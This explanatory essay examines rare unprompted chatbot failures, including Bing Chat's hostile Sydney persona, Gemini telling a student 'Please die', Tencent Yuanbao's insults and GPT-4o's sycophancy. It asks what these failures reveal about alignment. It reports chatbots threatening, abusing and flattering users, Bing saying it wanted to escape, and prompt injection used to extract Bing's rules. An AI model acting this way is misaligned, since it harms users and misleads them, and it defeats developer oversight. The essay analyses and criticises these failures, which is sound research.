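# Unprompted rare failures of deployed chatbots as evidence about their alignment

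## What counts as an unprompted failure, and why rare ones might matter

An unprompted failure is harmful or bizarre chatbot output that the user did not ask for or try to elicit. Popular chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Tencent's Yuanbao run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Hundreds of millions of people use them, mostly for tasks like emails, homework and code, and mostly without incident. Five episodes have made unprompted failures well known. Microsoft's Bing Chat turned hostile towards users in February 2023, Gemini abused a student in November 2024, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered people, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and long ChatGPT conversations went badly wrong for some users in crisis.

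A smaller, simpler case occurred in January 2026, when a Yuanbao user asked for help debugging and changing some code. His messages contained nothing sensitive, according to his account in The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), but Yuanbao insulted him twice within two hours, with replies including "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" Tencent apologised and, according to the local news site EyeShenzhen (2026), confirmed from its logs that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger the reply.

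People can accept all of this and still disagree about what the failures show. A chatbot that helps politely nearly all the time but swears at a handful of people may simply have a bug, or its politeness may always have been superficial, with the insults showing what it is really like. The disagreement is about alignment, the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend, for reasons that hold up in new situations. A low failure rate is good evidence that the system is reliable, but much weaker evidence about its reasons.

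### How developers build and run a chat assistant

The developer starts with pretraining, which has a network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of web pages, books and code, and adjusts the network's internal numbers a little after each guess. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including the exasperated replies that programmers leave for beginners on forums. It has no settled character and will continue a sermon or a quarrel, depending on which opening it is given.

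Post-training turns this into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update, describes the steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from a reward signal built on human ratings, developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI combines many signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. If training succeeds, the model ends up with a stable persona, the character it presents in its replies.

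After release, the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation, and only the text in front of it changes. The operator puts a system prompt at the top: standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. Then comes the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and sometimes notes that the product has saved from previous chats. From all of this the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

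P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. Unless the software cuts off the unlikeliest tokens, no reply has a probability of exactly zero. Rudeness also feeds on itself, because each insulting sentence becomes part of the text that the model is continuing.

Researchers can measure how small these probabilities get. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied individual queries and estimated the share of sampled replies to each that would show a given behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries had a small but non-zero probability, including ones that the model refused on most attempts. Their main experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, so the numbers do not carry over to polite coding questions, although sampling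 can produce rare behaviours there in the same way.

A failure can originate in any of these layers. Yuanbao's insults read like an impatient forum post, so they may come from pretraining data, though nobody outside Tencent can check that guess. Fine-tuning can leave gaps where a model acts out of character. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for kinds of ordinary question that draw out-of-character answers. They found that a question about technological timelines is far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy when it is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list. They suspect that training on a patchwork of separate datasets teaches models accidental associations like this one. Reinforcement learning can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI believes that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably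 helped push GPT-4o towards flattery.

In deployment, a line in the system prompt can change the behaviour of every copy at once, for better or worse. OpenAI changed the system prompt to quickly reduce the flattery before it could restore the older model. Failures can also arise from the conversation itself. In February 2026 a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, got an obscenity in place of the greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output during multi-turn interactions, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

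*Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Tencent blamed the January insults on a low-probability error in the generation process. That is true of almost any rare bad reply, and it explains very little. The random draw only selects from the options the other layers provide, so it doesn't explain why "get lost" had any appreciable probability as an answer to a request about code.

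### Degrees of provocation

Whether a failure is unprompted is a matter of degree, because some users provoke chatbots more than others, often without meaning to. For example, a tenant might paste in a draft letter to his landlord and ask for a shorter version. If the chatbot replies with an insult, he did nothing to provoke it.

Now suppose he is upset and writes, "You've ruined this letter three times, are you even trying?" Rude text is more likely to follow in a rude conversation. But anyone who sells a chatbot to the public has to expect annoyed customers, so an abusive reply is still clearly a product failure.

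Later the tenant forgets the letter and asks, out of curiosity, what the chatbot would do if it had no rules. He isn't trying to break anything, but his question invites a dramatic answer, and the training data contains many from science fiction. Deliberate attack is at the far end of the scale. The tenant pastes in a page of instructions that someone designed to make the model drop its rules, tells it to threaten him, and posts the result online. Researchers call such input an adversarial prompt, or a jailbreak. A threat obtained this way shows that the defences can be bypassed, but it is almost no evidence of how the chatbot would behave when he asked about the letter.

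Professional testers make a similar distinction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which probes the company's AI products for weaknesses. In the team's scheme for describing tests, the tester may play either a hostile user, such as a scammer, or a typical user who runs into the failure by accident. Rahn and colleagues built the distinction into their search by using a filter model to measure how explicitly a query requests bad behaviour, so that the search favours surprising violations.

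Real cases are hard to place on the scale. The January Yuanbao case belongs at the neutral end if Tencent described the logs accurately. The February case might belong slightly higher, since the user had kept asking for changes, although the report contains no sign that he was abusive. Screenshots are rarely enough to decide, because they leave out the system prompt and any saved memory.

Published failure rates tend not to account for how far the user prompted the failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that harassing content appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic from March 2026. The paper's definition covers abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group, and does not mention whether the user wanted it. The rate could therefore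 include both a vicious poem that a user requested about his boss and swearing at a user who asked about code, and the unprompted share is unknown.

### When an average is enough

The average-case standard judges a system by the mean of h(x), the harm that results from input x, over its typical use. The worst-case standard judges it by the maximum of h(x) over all inputs it might meet. One insult among millions of replies barely changes the mean but could determine the maximum.

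Which standard is appropriate depends on how much harm an error does and how fast someone can fix it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) made this precise in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour then matters, taken over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When users start sending unfamiliar inputs, the system may do badly until the developers have trained it on them. Because each mistake does little harm, the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm in total, and nobody has to foresee the difficult cases.

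In his formal version the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming that the system acts well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on an error takes effect. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned one, to be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions increases. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining catches up, is small relative to everything at stake. Christiano also acknowledges that the standard proof covers only convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class that excludes neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for networks, on heuristic grounds.

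A chatbot that insults a programmer fits the low-stakes picture fairly well. The user is hurt and posts a screenshot, and the company retrains the model. But k counts decisions rather than days, and a popular chatbot makes a great many decisions in a day. OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on a Thursday, patched the system prompt late on Sunday night and started the full rollback on Monday, which took about another 24 hours. That is quick by the standards of most industries, but the flattering model still answered the public for days. ρ is also not always small. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person and that person dies, later retraining cannot repair the error, and good average performance with other users does not make up for it.

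The low-stakes argument also requires a training signal that scores errors as errors, because retraining corrects only those. Christiano assumes a good objective at this step because he studied the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding one. A training signal can miss flattery because people often like it. OpenAI's offline tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it too. Christiano himself warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still deteriorate little by little if humans cannot understand what the system is doing. A commenter under his post later called the low-stakes problem more or less solved. The GPT-4o episode gives that view mixed support. The measurements failed, but the company then noticed the problem and reversed course within days, which is roughly how correction is supposed to work.

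*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on the same forum, separates several reasons for focusing on the worst case that people often conflate. If an adversary is optimising against you, a single flaw is enough, because the adversary will look for it. If a process with no such aim is selecting from a large space of possibilities, the important question is how common the bad ones are. The post applies this distinction to how training selects a model, but it also applies to users. A jailbreaker searches for a bad reply. Unprompted failures happen to users like the tenant with his letter, who are not looking for one, so the first thing to ask about these failures is how often they occur.

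The volume of use makes this less reassuring. Jones and colleagues point out that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The public will therefore encounter failures that no tester saw. If even one instance of an error would be too many, its rate has to be extremely low. Later work at ARC, the research group that Christiano founded, aims to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophe and train it until that estimate is acceptably low.

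### Evidence about the model, the method or the company

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have yet occurred. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. AI evaluators usually call this a "propensity". *Thinking about propensity evaluations* quotes a definition of it as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another, and *PropensityBench*, a 2026 benchmark, contrasts what a model can do with what it would do. Any model that has learned from the internet can produce an insult, so the interesting question is when it would.

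The failure rate alone doesn't show whether a rare failure is random noise or comes from a disposition that certain requests trigger. Suppose two chatbots each insult the user in one reply out of 100,000. Chatbot A has the same small chance of doing so on every request. Chatbot B is always polite, except that it insults everyone who asks for a third correction to their website code, which happens in one request out of 100,000. Rerunning the offending conversation many times would tell the two apart, because chatbot B would insult the user every time and chatbot A almost never would.

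Tencent described a low-probability error, which suggests something like chatbot A. The reports look a bit more like chatbot B, because the same user was insulted twice in two hours and, according to TechNode, multiple users shared similar replies, all from code modification tasks. This remains a suspicion without the reruns.

A failure may also be evidence about the training method. If models from several companies misbehave in related ways, the cause may be the method they share rather than a quirk of one model. Rahn and colleagues tested seven models, from developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found violations that innocuous questions could trigger. This points towards the method, but developers also train on overlapping text from the web, so it is hard to separate the effects of the method from those of the data.

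A failure can also be evidence about the company that deployed the model. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no deployment tests for sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their interests. It launched the update because the user trial was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. That is evidence about how OpenAI weighed testers' impressions against a metric in April 2025, regardless of what researchers later learn about the model's dispositions. The company's care and the model's dispositions are separate questions, since a careful company can release a model with a harmful trigger that no feasible test would have found, and a careless one can cause a scandal by putting one bad line in the system prompt of an ordinary model.

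## Bing Chat's hostile persona, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GeekWire reported that Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi called the product "the next generation of search and browsing" at the launch. Eight days later, Microsoft publicly explained why the chatbot sometimes took the wrong tone with users.

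The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI. According to Microsoft's account of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023), the software gave the model the top results of a web search along with the conversation and the system prompt. The model was therefore often continuing text that people on the web had partly written, and within days some of them were writing about Bing. Semafor reported that Microsoft had code-named the chatbot Sydney several years earlier. Users began using the name for the emotional, quarrelsome persona that appeared when conversations went wrong.

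### What the users did and what they got

*AI #1*, a roundup of the exchanges by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Marvin von Hagen's as the one that could be said to have "started it all". Von Hagen had tweeted a list of Bing's internal rules. People had learned to make the chatbot print such rules by prompt injection, which means writing text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) dates Ars Technica's report of the trick to 10 February. The tweet later came up when von Hagen was talking to Bing, presumably through a web search. The chatbot called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", told him not to hack it again, and wrote: "My rules are more important than not harming you."

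It is hard to say how much von Hagen provoked Bing Chat in this exchange. Publishing its rules was a hostile act towards the product, or at least publicized one, and the threats were about that. But he seems to have published them outside the conversation, and a search engine that threatens users over their old tweets has failed, whatever the tweets said.

The Avatar case is much easier to interpret because the user did nothing adversarial. The user asked where the new Avatar film was showing nearby. It had come out in December 2022, but Bing insisted that the year was still 2022, and a model that puts the date earlier in that year will treat the film as unreleased. The user disputed the year, as almost anyone would. In the argument that followed, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and added, "You have not been a good user."

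Other users ran into milder versions of this behavior. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) mentions several who could not get a correct answer about the current year. GeekWire's own reporter had a long exchange in which Bing drew some impressive inferences but also made basic mistakes and denied that it was wrong.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing for two hours on the evening of 14 February. The chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). It also told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Another report in Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he was "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened" afterwards.

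Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system, and different parts of the conversation belong at different points on the scale. He asked Bing to imagine the darkest part of a "shadow self" and describe its ultimate fantasy, while assuring it that the scenario was hypothetical and broke no rules. Bing produced a list that included manufacturing a deadly virus, which is close to what he asked for. His request resembles the tenant's question about a chatbot with no rules, but it is more insistent. By contrast, Roose had not asked for Bing's declarations of love, and when he replied that he loved his wife, Bing argued with him. But by then he had spent a long time drawing out an emotional character, and a love scene is a fairly natural continuation of that sort of text.

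Most of the other famous examples come from a list in Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on an alignment forum. Bing told one user that it didn't care whether they were "dead or alive". It called another its "enemy" after they pointed out that prompt injection worked on it. Hubinger could not be certain that every screenshot was real, although he thought the repetitive style would be hard for a human to fake. Because the list collects the worst conversations that people posted, it can't show how common they were.

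Readers of the post disagreed about how much the users had contributed to Bing's hostility. One commenter thought that most of the prompts would have annoyed a person too, and that Bing was no worse than a normal but insecure human. Another, replying to a similar point, said that the users were poking Bing, but that nobody had programmed it to lash out and the same pokes would not have produced anything similar from ChatGPT. The second argument is better because it compares how much hostility a given message produces in different chatbots, rather than judging how rude the message looks. A third commenter had about four conversations with Bing without looking for bad behaviour, and in one of them it became defensive and suspicious over an innocent question about ASCII art.

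### Long conversations

On 15 February, the night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week. It reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. Microsoft said the problems arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", where Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unintended tone.

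Microsoft said the hostile replies occurred because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering and because the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. It added that the mirroring took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, was more specific on Twitter, blaming a tagging problem that left the model unable to distinguish who had written what. If someone in the text is arguing, the most likely continuation is more argument, so a model that can't distinguish the speakers may write the user's next angry line instead of its own reply.

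Some invented numbers show why this makes length so important. Suppose that a polite chatbot has a small chance ε of turning hostile at each reply, and that once hostile it stays hostile, because its own insults are now part of the text. The expected number of hostile replies in a conversation of T turns is then, as long as εT is small, about

ε × T(T + 1)/2

If ε is one in a thousand, a 5-turn conversation contains 0.015 hostile replies on average and a 50-turn conversation contains about 1.3, or about 85 times as many. If the chatbot returned to normal after every hostile reply, the increase would be only tenfold.

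Microsoft soon cut T by limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the conversation before starting a new session. In its second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft justified the limits by saying that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

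These figures mix questions, turns and messages, but they give a rough range. If messages include Bing's replies, 15 questions make about 30 messages, so between 1% and 10% of conversations reached the length at which Microsoft expected problems. If only the user's messages count, about 10% did. Either way, that is at least 10,000 of every million conversations.

None of this is a harm rate. Microsoft did not publish the share of long conversations that turned hostile, or the share of short ones. The 71% covers ratings of answers, and a thumbs-down might mean a wrong football score. GeekWire's reporter, who used Bing daily, thought that stories like Roose's distracted from a real advance by dwelling on edge cases. That is a fair complaint by the average-case standard, and the 71% supports it. It doesn't help with the question of what the model would do at turn 30. (How averages can hide long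 conversations is a general problem, which a later section covers.)

Conversation length also doesn't explain some cases. Bing got the year wrong early in the Avatar argument, and the ASCII art question was innocuous. Longer conversations may have made a stubborn chatbot abusive, but they don't explain why it was stubborn to begin with.

The limit shortened conversations without changing the model. If the model was disposed to turn hostile late in an argument, it presumably still was the next day, but users could no longer get that far. Parakhin himself called the restriction "not the best way—just the fastest", and when he asked his followers about loosening it, 94% of the 64 who voted wanted longer conversations.

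### Earlier complaints from India

Parakhin also wrote that the behaviour was a surprise. According to Semafor, he tweeted that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said the markets were mostly India and Indonesia.

On 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India posted on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft was testing in Bing, was misbehaving. It had told her that she was "irrelevant and doomed" and was wasting her time and energy. In logs from that month that users later circulated, someone tells Sydney that a rival chatbot is better, gets a bad-tempered reply and threatens to report Sydney to its creator, which Sydney calls "a futile attempt". Another person on the forum wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely".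 The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the users were talking about, and asked whether this was a Bing issue. After reporters found the posts, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Bing at Microsoft, acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* treats the posts as a reason to question the ethics of the early release. The posts certainly show that Microsoft wasn't listening to its own testers, but they are weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurred. A few complaints in a year could mean that the behaviour was rare or that most people who encountered it didn't report it.

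Which model the testers used also matters. Microsoft told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, on earlier models. Parakhin described gradual changes from a model that predated the OpenAI partnership's latest work to the best model OpenAI had produced. Months of testing an older model without trouble are no evidence that a newer one is safe, so even if his claim had been accurate, it would have been less reassuring than it sounded.

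The November complaints might have concerned the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests in India used GPT-4, which was then unreleased. According to his account in the NZ Herald, Microsoft had not obtained approval from the two companies' joint safety board, which learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely. Microsoft's spokesman initially denied this, according to a copy of the same article on The Lowdown Blog (2024).

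In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation repeated the claim that the tests used GPT-4 and bypassed the board, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft has stated that the board's process did cover GPT-4. That statement and Kokotajlo's story could both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 before the worldwide launch. If Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft already had hostile output from very nearly the same system more than two months before the launch.

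In the late summer of 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI staff began trying to make GPT-4 produce harmful responses. Teams later tested the Bing product as well. For tests at scale, experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a model simulated the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

This kind of testing covers only the situations its templates describe. Parakhin said that the team had focused on accuracy, security and the usual categories of harmful content, that most real conversations lasted one to three turns, and that the simulated user was "very nice by default". Short conversations with a polite simulated user were unlikely to show how the chatbot would respond to a person who argued with it about the date.

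### Why Bing was so different from ChatGPT

ChatGPT made things up and was easy to jailbreak, but it rarely threatened anyone. Hubinger was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned Bing by comparison. What he called "the scary hypothesis" was that Bing might run on a newer and larger model, and that it might be harder to train larger models not to act as though they had interests to defend.

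Hubinger's evidence was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a paper he had helped write. It found that larger models expressed a desire for self-preservation more often when they played an assistant. One commenter pointed out that this evidence fit Sydney poorly, since the same paper found larger models more sycophantic, while Sydney argued with its users over what year it was. Hubinger wrote that he did not know the cause of Sydney's behavior, and in the discussion he accepted that other explanations were plausible, such as deliberate training towards a different personality.

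Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed a less alarming cause in the same discussion. He guessed that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. ChatGPT's success had started a race, he reasoned, and a few months was very little time to set up human ratings and reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning on examples is far simpler. At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, had described the safety work in terms of fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic labelling, without mentioning anything like RLHF. Branwen also thought that Bing's repetitive sentence patterns resembled those of a base model.

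The hypothesis explains the escalation particularly well. A model fine-tuned only on other people's good dialogues gets little training in how to continue after it has replied badly, so one bad reply puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where the next is likely to be worse. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so it can correct such mistakes. Branwen contrasted ChatGPT, which tended to return to its usual manner after a lapse, with Bing, which kept going, and the two correspond to the chatbots that do and don't recover in the sum above.

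Live search may have made the hostility worse. Once the web contained articles about a deranged chatbot named Sydney, asking Bing about itself could cause the software to insert those articles into the model's input, giving the model a detailed description of a character to play. This would fit the von Hagen exchange and a case from 14 February in which a user fed Bing an Ars Technica article and Bing, according to the site's headline, "loses its mind".

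The Wall Street Journal later published a report that Branwen took as proof. Citing people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft in early 2023 against rushing out an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training. OpenAI had said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time, but Microsoft went ahead with the release.

Microsoft confirmed that Bing used GPT-4 and that it had worked with the model for months before the public release in March 2023. Hubinger and Branwen were right, then, that Bing had a newer and more capable model than ChatGPT, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. The warning is still open to dispute because it rests on the Journal's unnamed sources.

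Nobody has confirmed that Microsoft skipped RLHF. The Journal mentioned "more training", which could mean RLHF or something else. Microsoft's public list of safety measures doesn't include RLHF, but it may leave out a lot. On 1 March, Parakhin explained a new menu of chat styles by referring to "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so some versions had received RLHF by then. Branwen reads this as a sign that earlier versions had not.

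Charles Duhigg's account in The New Yorker of how Microsoft prepared its version of GPT-4 conflicts with Branwen's view. Duhigg describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers, a method he calls RLHF. Branwen admitted that he could not reconcile this with the other evidence, and suspected that Duhigg's sources had moved work done after the scandal to before it. He may be right, but he may also have favoured this explanation because it fits his theory. The February model had probably received little or no RLHF, and it is unclear which.

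The simplest form of the scary hypothesis has held up less well. OpenAI says it spent about six months fine-tuning GPT-4 with human feedback, and the version it released in March did not become known for threatening people. So a model as capable as GPT-4 was not bound to be hostile after post-training. It may still be true that larger models need more work before they behave well, and Microsoft may not have done that work on Bing.

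A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a more basic question about whether the threats meant anything, arguing that a model can output a threat without any internal process that plans to carry it out, just as it can output a false date. Hubinger answered that he was using a simpler test, whether the chatbot did what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. The chatbot was misaligned by that test whether or not it planned to act on its threats, but the commenter's point does make the screenshots poor evidence of hidden aims.

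### Karnofsky's "yes and no"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had been writing about the danger that AI systems might develop aims of their own and defeat humanity. Readers wondered whether Bing was an early sign of this danger. Karnofsky answered "yes and no" in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He had no access to the chatbot and relied on tweets and articles.

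On the "no" side, he thought that Bing was probably acting out a kind of story from its training data. He worried about ambitious trial-and-error training that gives a system dangerous goals, and he doubted that Bing's training had much potential to do this. He adopted Branwen's guess that Bing had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, and concluded that the problem might be straightforward to fix. He also saw no prospect of Bing itself causing a global catastrophe.

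His "yes" was about the companies, which were racing to build larger systems with very little idea of what went on inside them. No one could clearly explain why Bing Chat behaved as it did, and he found that ignorance more disturbing than the threats. If market pressure had led a company to release a chatbot in this state, it might one day lead to the release of a system powerful enough for the mistake to be fatal.

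The "yes" has stronger support than the "no". It requires only that Microsoft released the chatbot and that outsiders were left guessing, and the India complaints and the Journal's report have since added support. The reassuring "no" depends largely on Branwen's guess, so it is no more certain than that guess. Karnofsky himself qualified it, writing that acting out a story could also be dangerous. He expected Bing to become less weird, but warned that an easy change in behaviour "might even provide false reassurance".

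### What the case can show about RLHF

If Microsoft skipped RLHF, the episode is evidence about the alternatives to RLHF rather than a failure of RLHF itself. Microsoft had a fine-tuned model, a system prompt, automatic filters and months of red-teaming by its own experts, and the chatbot still abused a user who wanted to see a film. The filters were good at catching familiar categories such as violence, but a violence filter would not catch a sentence like "You have not been a good user."

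The contrast with ChatGPT would then be evidence in favour of RLHF, but weak evidence, because the two chatbots also differed in their underlying model, system prompt, web access and perhaps the personality that their developers wanted. OpenAI's own GPT-4 is a closer comparison, since it came from the same model family, and it also favours RLHF. But both comparisons concern only how often hostile replies appeared, so they don't show whether human ratings remove a disposition to become hostile to users or only make its triggers harder to find.

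If Duhigg has the order of events right, the Sydney persona survived training in which hundreds of workers rated the model's answers hundreds of thousands of times. The fault might still lie in what they rated, because comparing two answers to a single question doesn't train a model to de-escalate in the twentieth turn of an argument. Microsoft could settle the order of events by publishing the date it first trained the chatbot on human ratings.

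## Gemini's abusive reply to a student, November 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini produced its best-known hostile reply in a conversation where nobody was arguing, whereas Bing mostly turned hostile during arguments. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about ageing, with his sister Sumedha next to him. Gemini answered a true/false question with a 60-word message that began "This is for you, human", called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended "Please die. Please."

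Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. His sister said someone who was alone and considering self-harm might have fared much worse. The severity of the harm could depend on the reader's state of mind, which the chatbot had no way to determine.

### The shared transcript

This case is better documented than most because Gemini lets users share a link to a whole conversation. Sumedha Reddy posted the link on Reddit along with her screenshots, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. Google also accepted that the reply was Gemini's, so a doctored image is not a concern.

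The shared conversation, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains 20 messages from the user. In the first eight, he worked on written answers about older people's finances, giving curt instructions such as "add more". After that he mostly pasted in quiz questions, four of which involved matching a type of abuse or neglect to a description. Gemini answered 19 of the 20 messages in its usual helpful manner, and the worst it did in those replies was misclassify financial blackmail as emotional abuse.

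The twentieth message is the first to contain two quiz questions, with no instruction about what to do with them. It opens with a statement about children who live in households headed by a grandparent, followed by "Question 15 options:" and "TrueFalse", a run-together word that had appeared in earlier messages without causing trouble. It continues with "Question 16 (1 point)", the word "Listen", some blank lines and a second statement, which claims that people's social networks expand as they age.

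The word "Listen" is more likely the label of a button that reads the quiz question aloud, copied by accident, than the hidden spoken command some readers suspected. In the visible text, the student isn't rude and doesn't ask for rudeness. If the transcript is complete, the case belongs at the neutral end of the provocation scale, alongside the case of the tenant who only wanted a shorter letter.

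### Google's response

Google told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It said the reply violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs, but did not specify the action. In a statement on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google called the reply an isolated incident "specific to this conversation". It was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated.

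The two statements suggest different causes. If language models just do this sometimes, blocking one conversation prevents almost nothing, because the next abusive reply will occur in a different one. Blocking makes more sense if something in the conversation triggered the abuse, but then it would have been useful to know what. The block also stopped outsiders from testing the conversation.

FOX Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that Google said an investigation found no systemic problem. Google could not rule out that someone had maliciously tried to elicit the reply. Tencent, by contrast, cleared its user after checking the logs. Reddy said he had done nothing to incite the message, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether users can manipulate Gemini into such a response.

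There were two failures. The model wrote the message, and then the safety filters that Google says Gemini has against disrespectful and dangerous content failed to block it. Explaining the model's behaviour doesn't explain why the filters missed a message that ended in "Please die".

### How chance can produce 60 words of abuse

A chatbot can write a long, coherent tirade through a random process because each word's probability depends on the words before it. Only the start of the tirade has to be improbable, since those words make the rest more likely.

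An example with invented probabilities shows how this works, treating each word as one token for simplicity. The obvious first word of an answer to a true/false question is "True" or "False". Suppose that "This" has a chance of 1 in 20, because some ordinary answers begin with "This statement is". The word "is" then follows half the time. Next comes "for", which leads away from any normal answer, so give it 1 chance in 1,000. After "This is for", let "you" have a probability of 1 in 5, and "human" 1 in 50 after that. The probability of the opening is

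0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million. The model is now continuing a message that some non-human speaker seems to be addressing to a human, and in science fiction such messages are often unfriendly. Suppose that each of the remaining 55 words has a 99% chance of keeping the message hostile. All of them will do so with probability 0.99⁵⁵, or about 0.58, so the whole outburst has a probability of about 1 in 17 million. If every group of five words had been as improbable as the first, the probability would have been 10⁻⁸⁴, and nobody would ever have seen the message.

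The 99% covers any hostile wording. Gemini's exact words were far less likely, since they were one of many possible hostile replies. But the later words were easy to predict from the earlier ones, because five consecutive sentences begin with "You are a" and the last four continue with a noun and "on", as in "a burden on society" and "a drain on the earth". Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, similarly told Information Age that a lot of human communication follows formulas and that models have become very good at reproducing them.

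Real models don't always continue what they have started, though. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) cut off 20 distressed replies by Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models, where the first emotional language appeared. They then had several models continue paraphrased versions. On the text questions, base models produced highly distressed continuations only 5% to 14% of the time, depending on the model. A first emotional phrase is a much weaker push than "This is for you, human", but the result shows that the 99% figure is an assumption about a particular model and opening. Post-training made Gemma's continuations more distressed on average and those of two other model families less distressed.

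### What might have caused the reply

The example does not show how small the first few probabilities were. If the reply was simply an unlucky draw, they were about as small as they would be after any other quiz question. Rerunning Reddy's conversation would then nearly always produce an ordinary answer, and similar abusive replies would occasionally appear in conversations about cooking or tax.

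The messy last message may instead have made an unusual opening much more likely. If it made "for" 50 times more likely in the invented example, the outburst would occur about once in 350,000 attempts. Reruns with the stray text would then fail more often than reruns without it. This would explain why Gemini failed on message 20 but not on the previous 19. It wouldn't explain the abuse, since a confused assistant would normally answer one of the two questions or ask what the user wanted.

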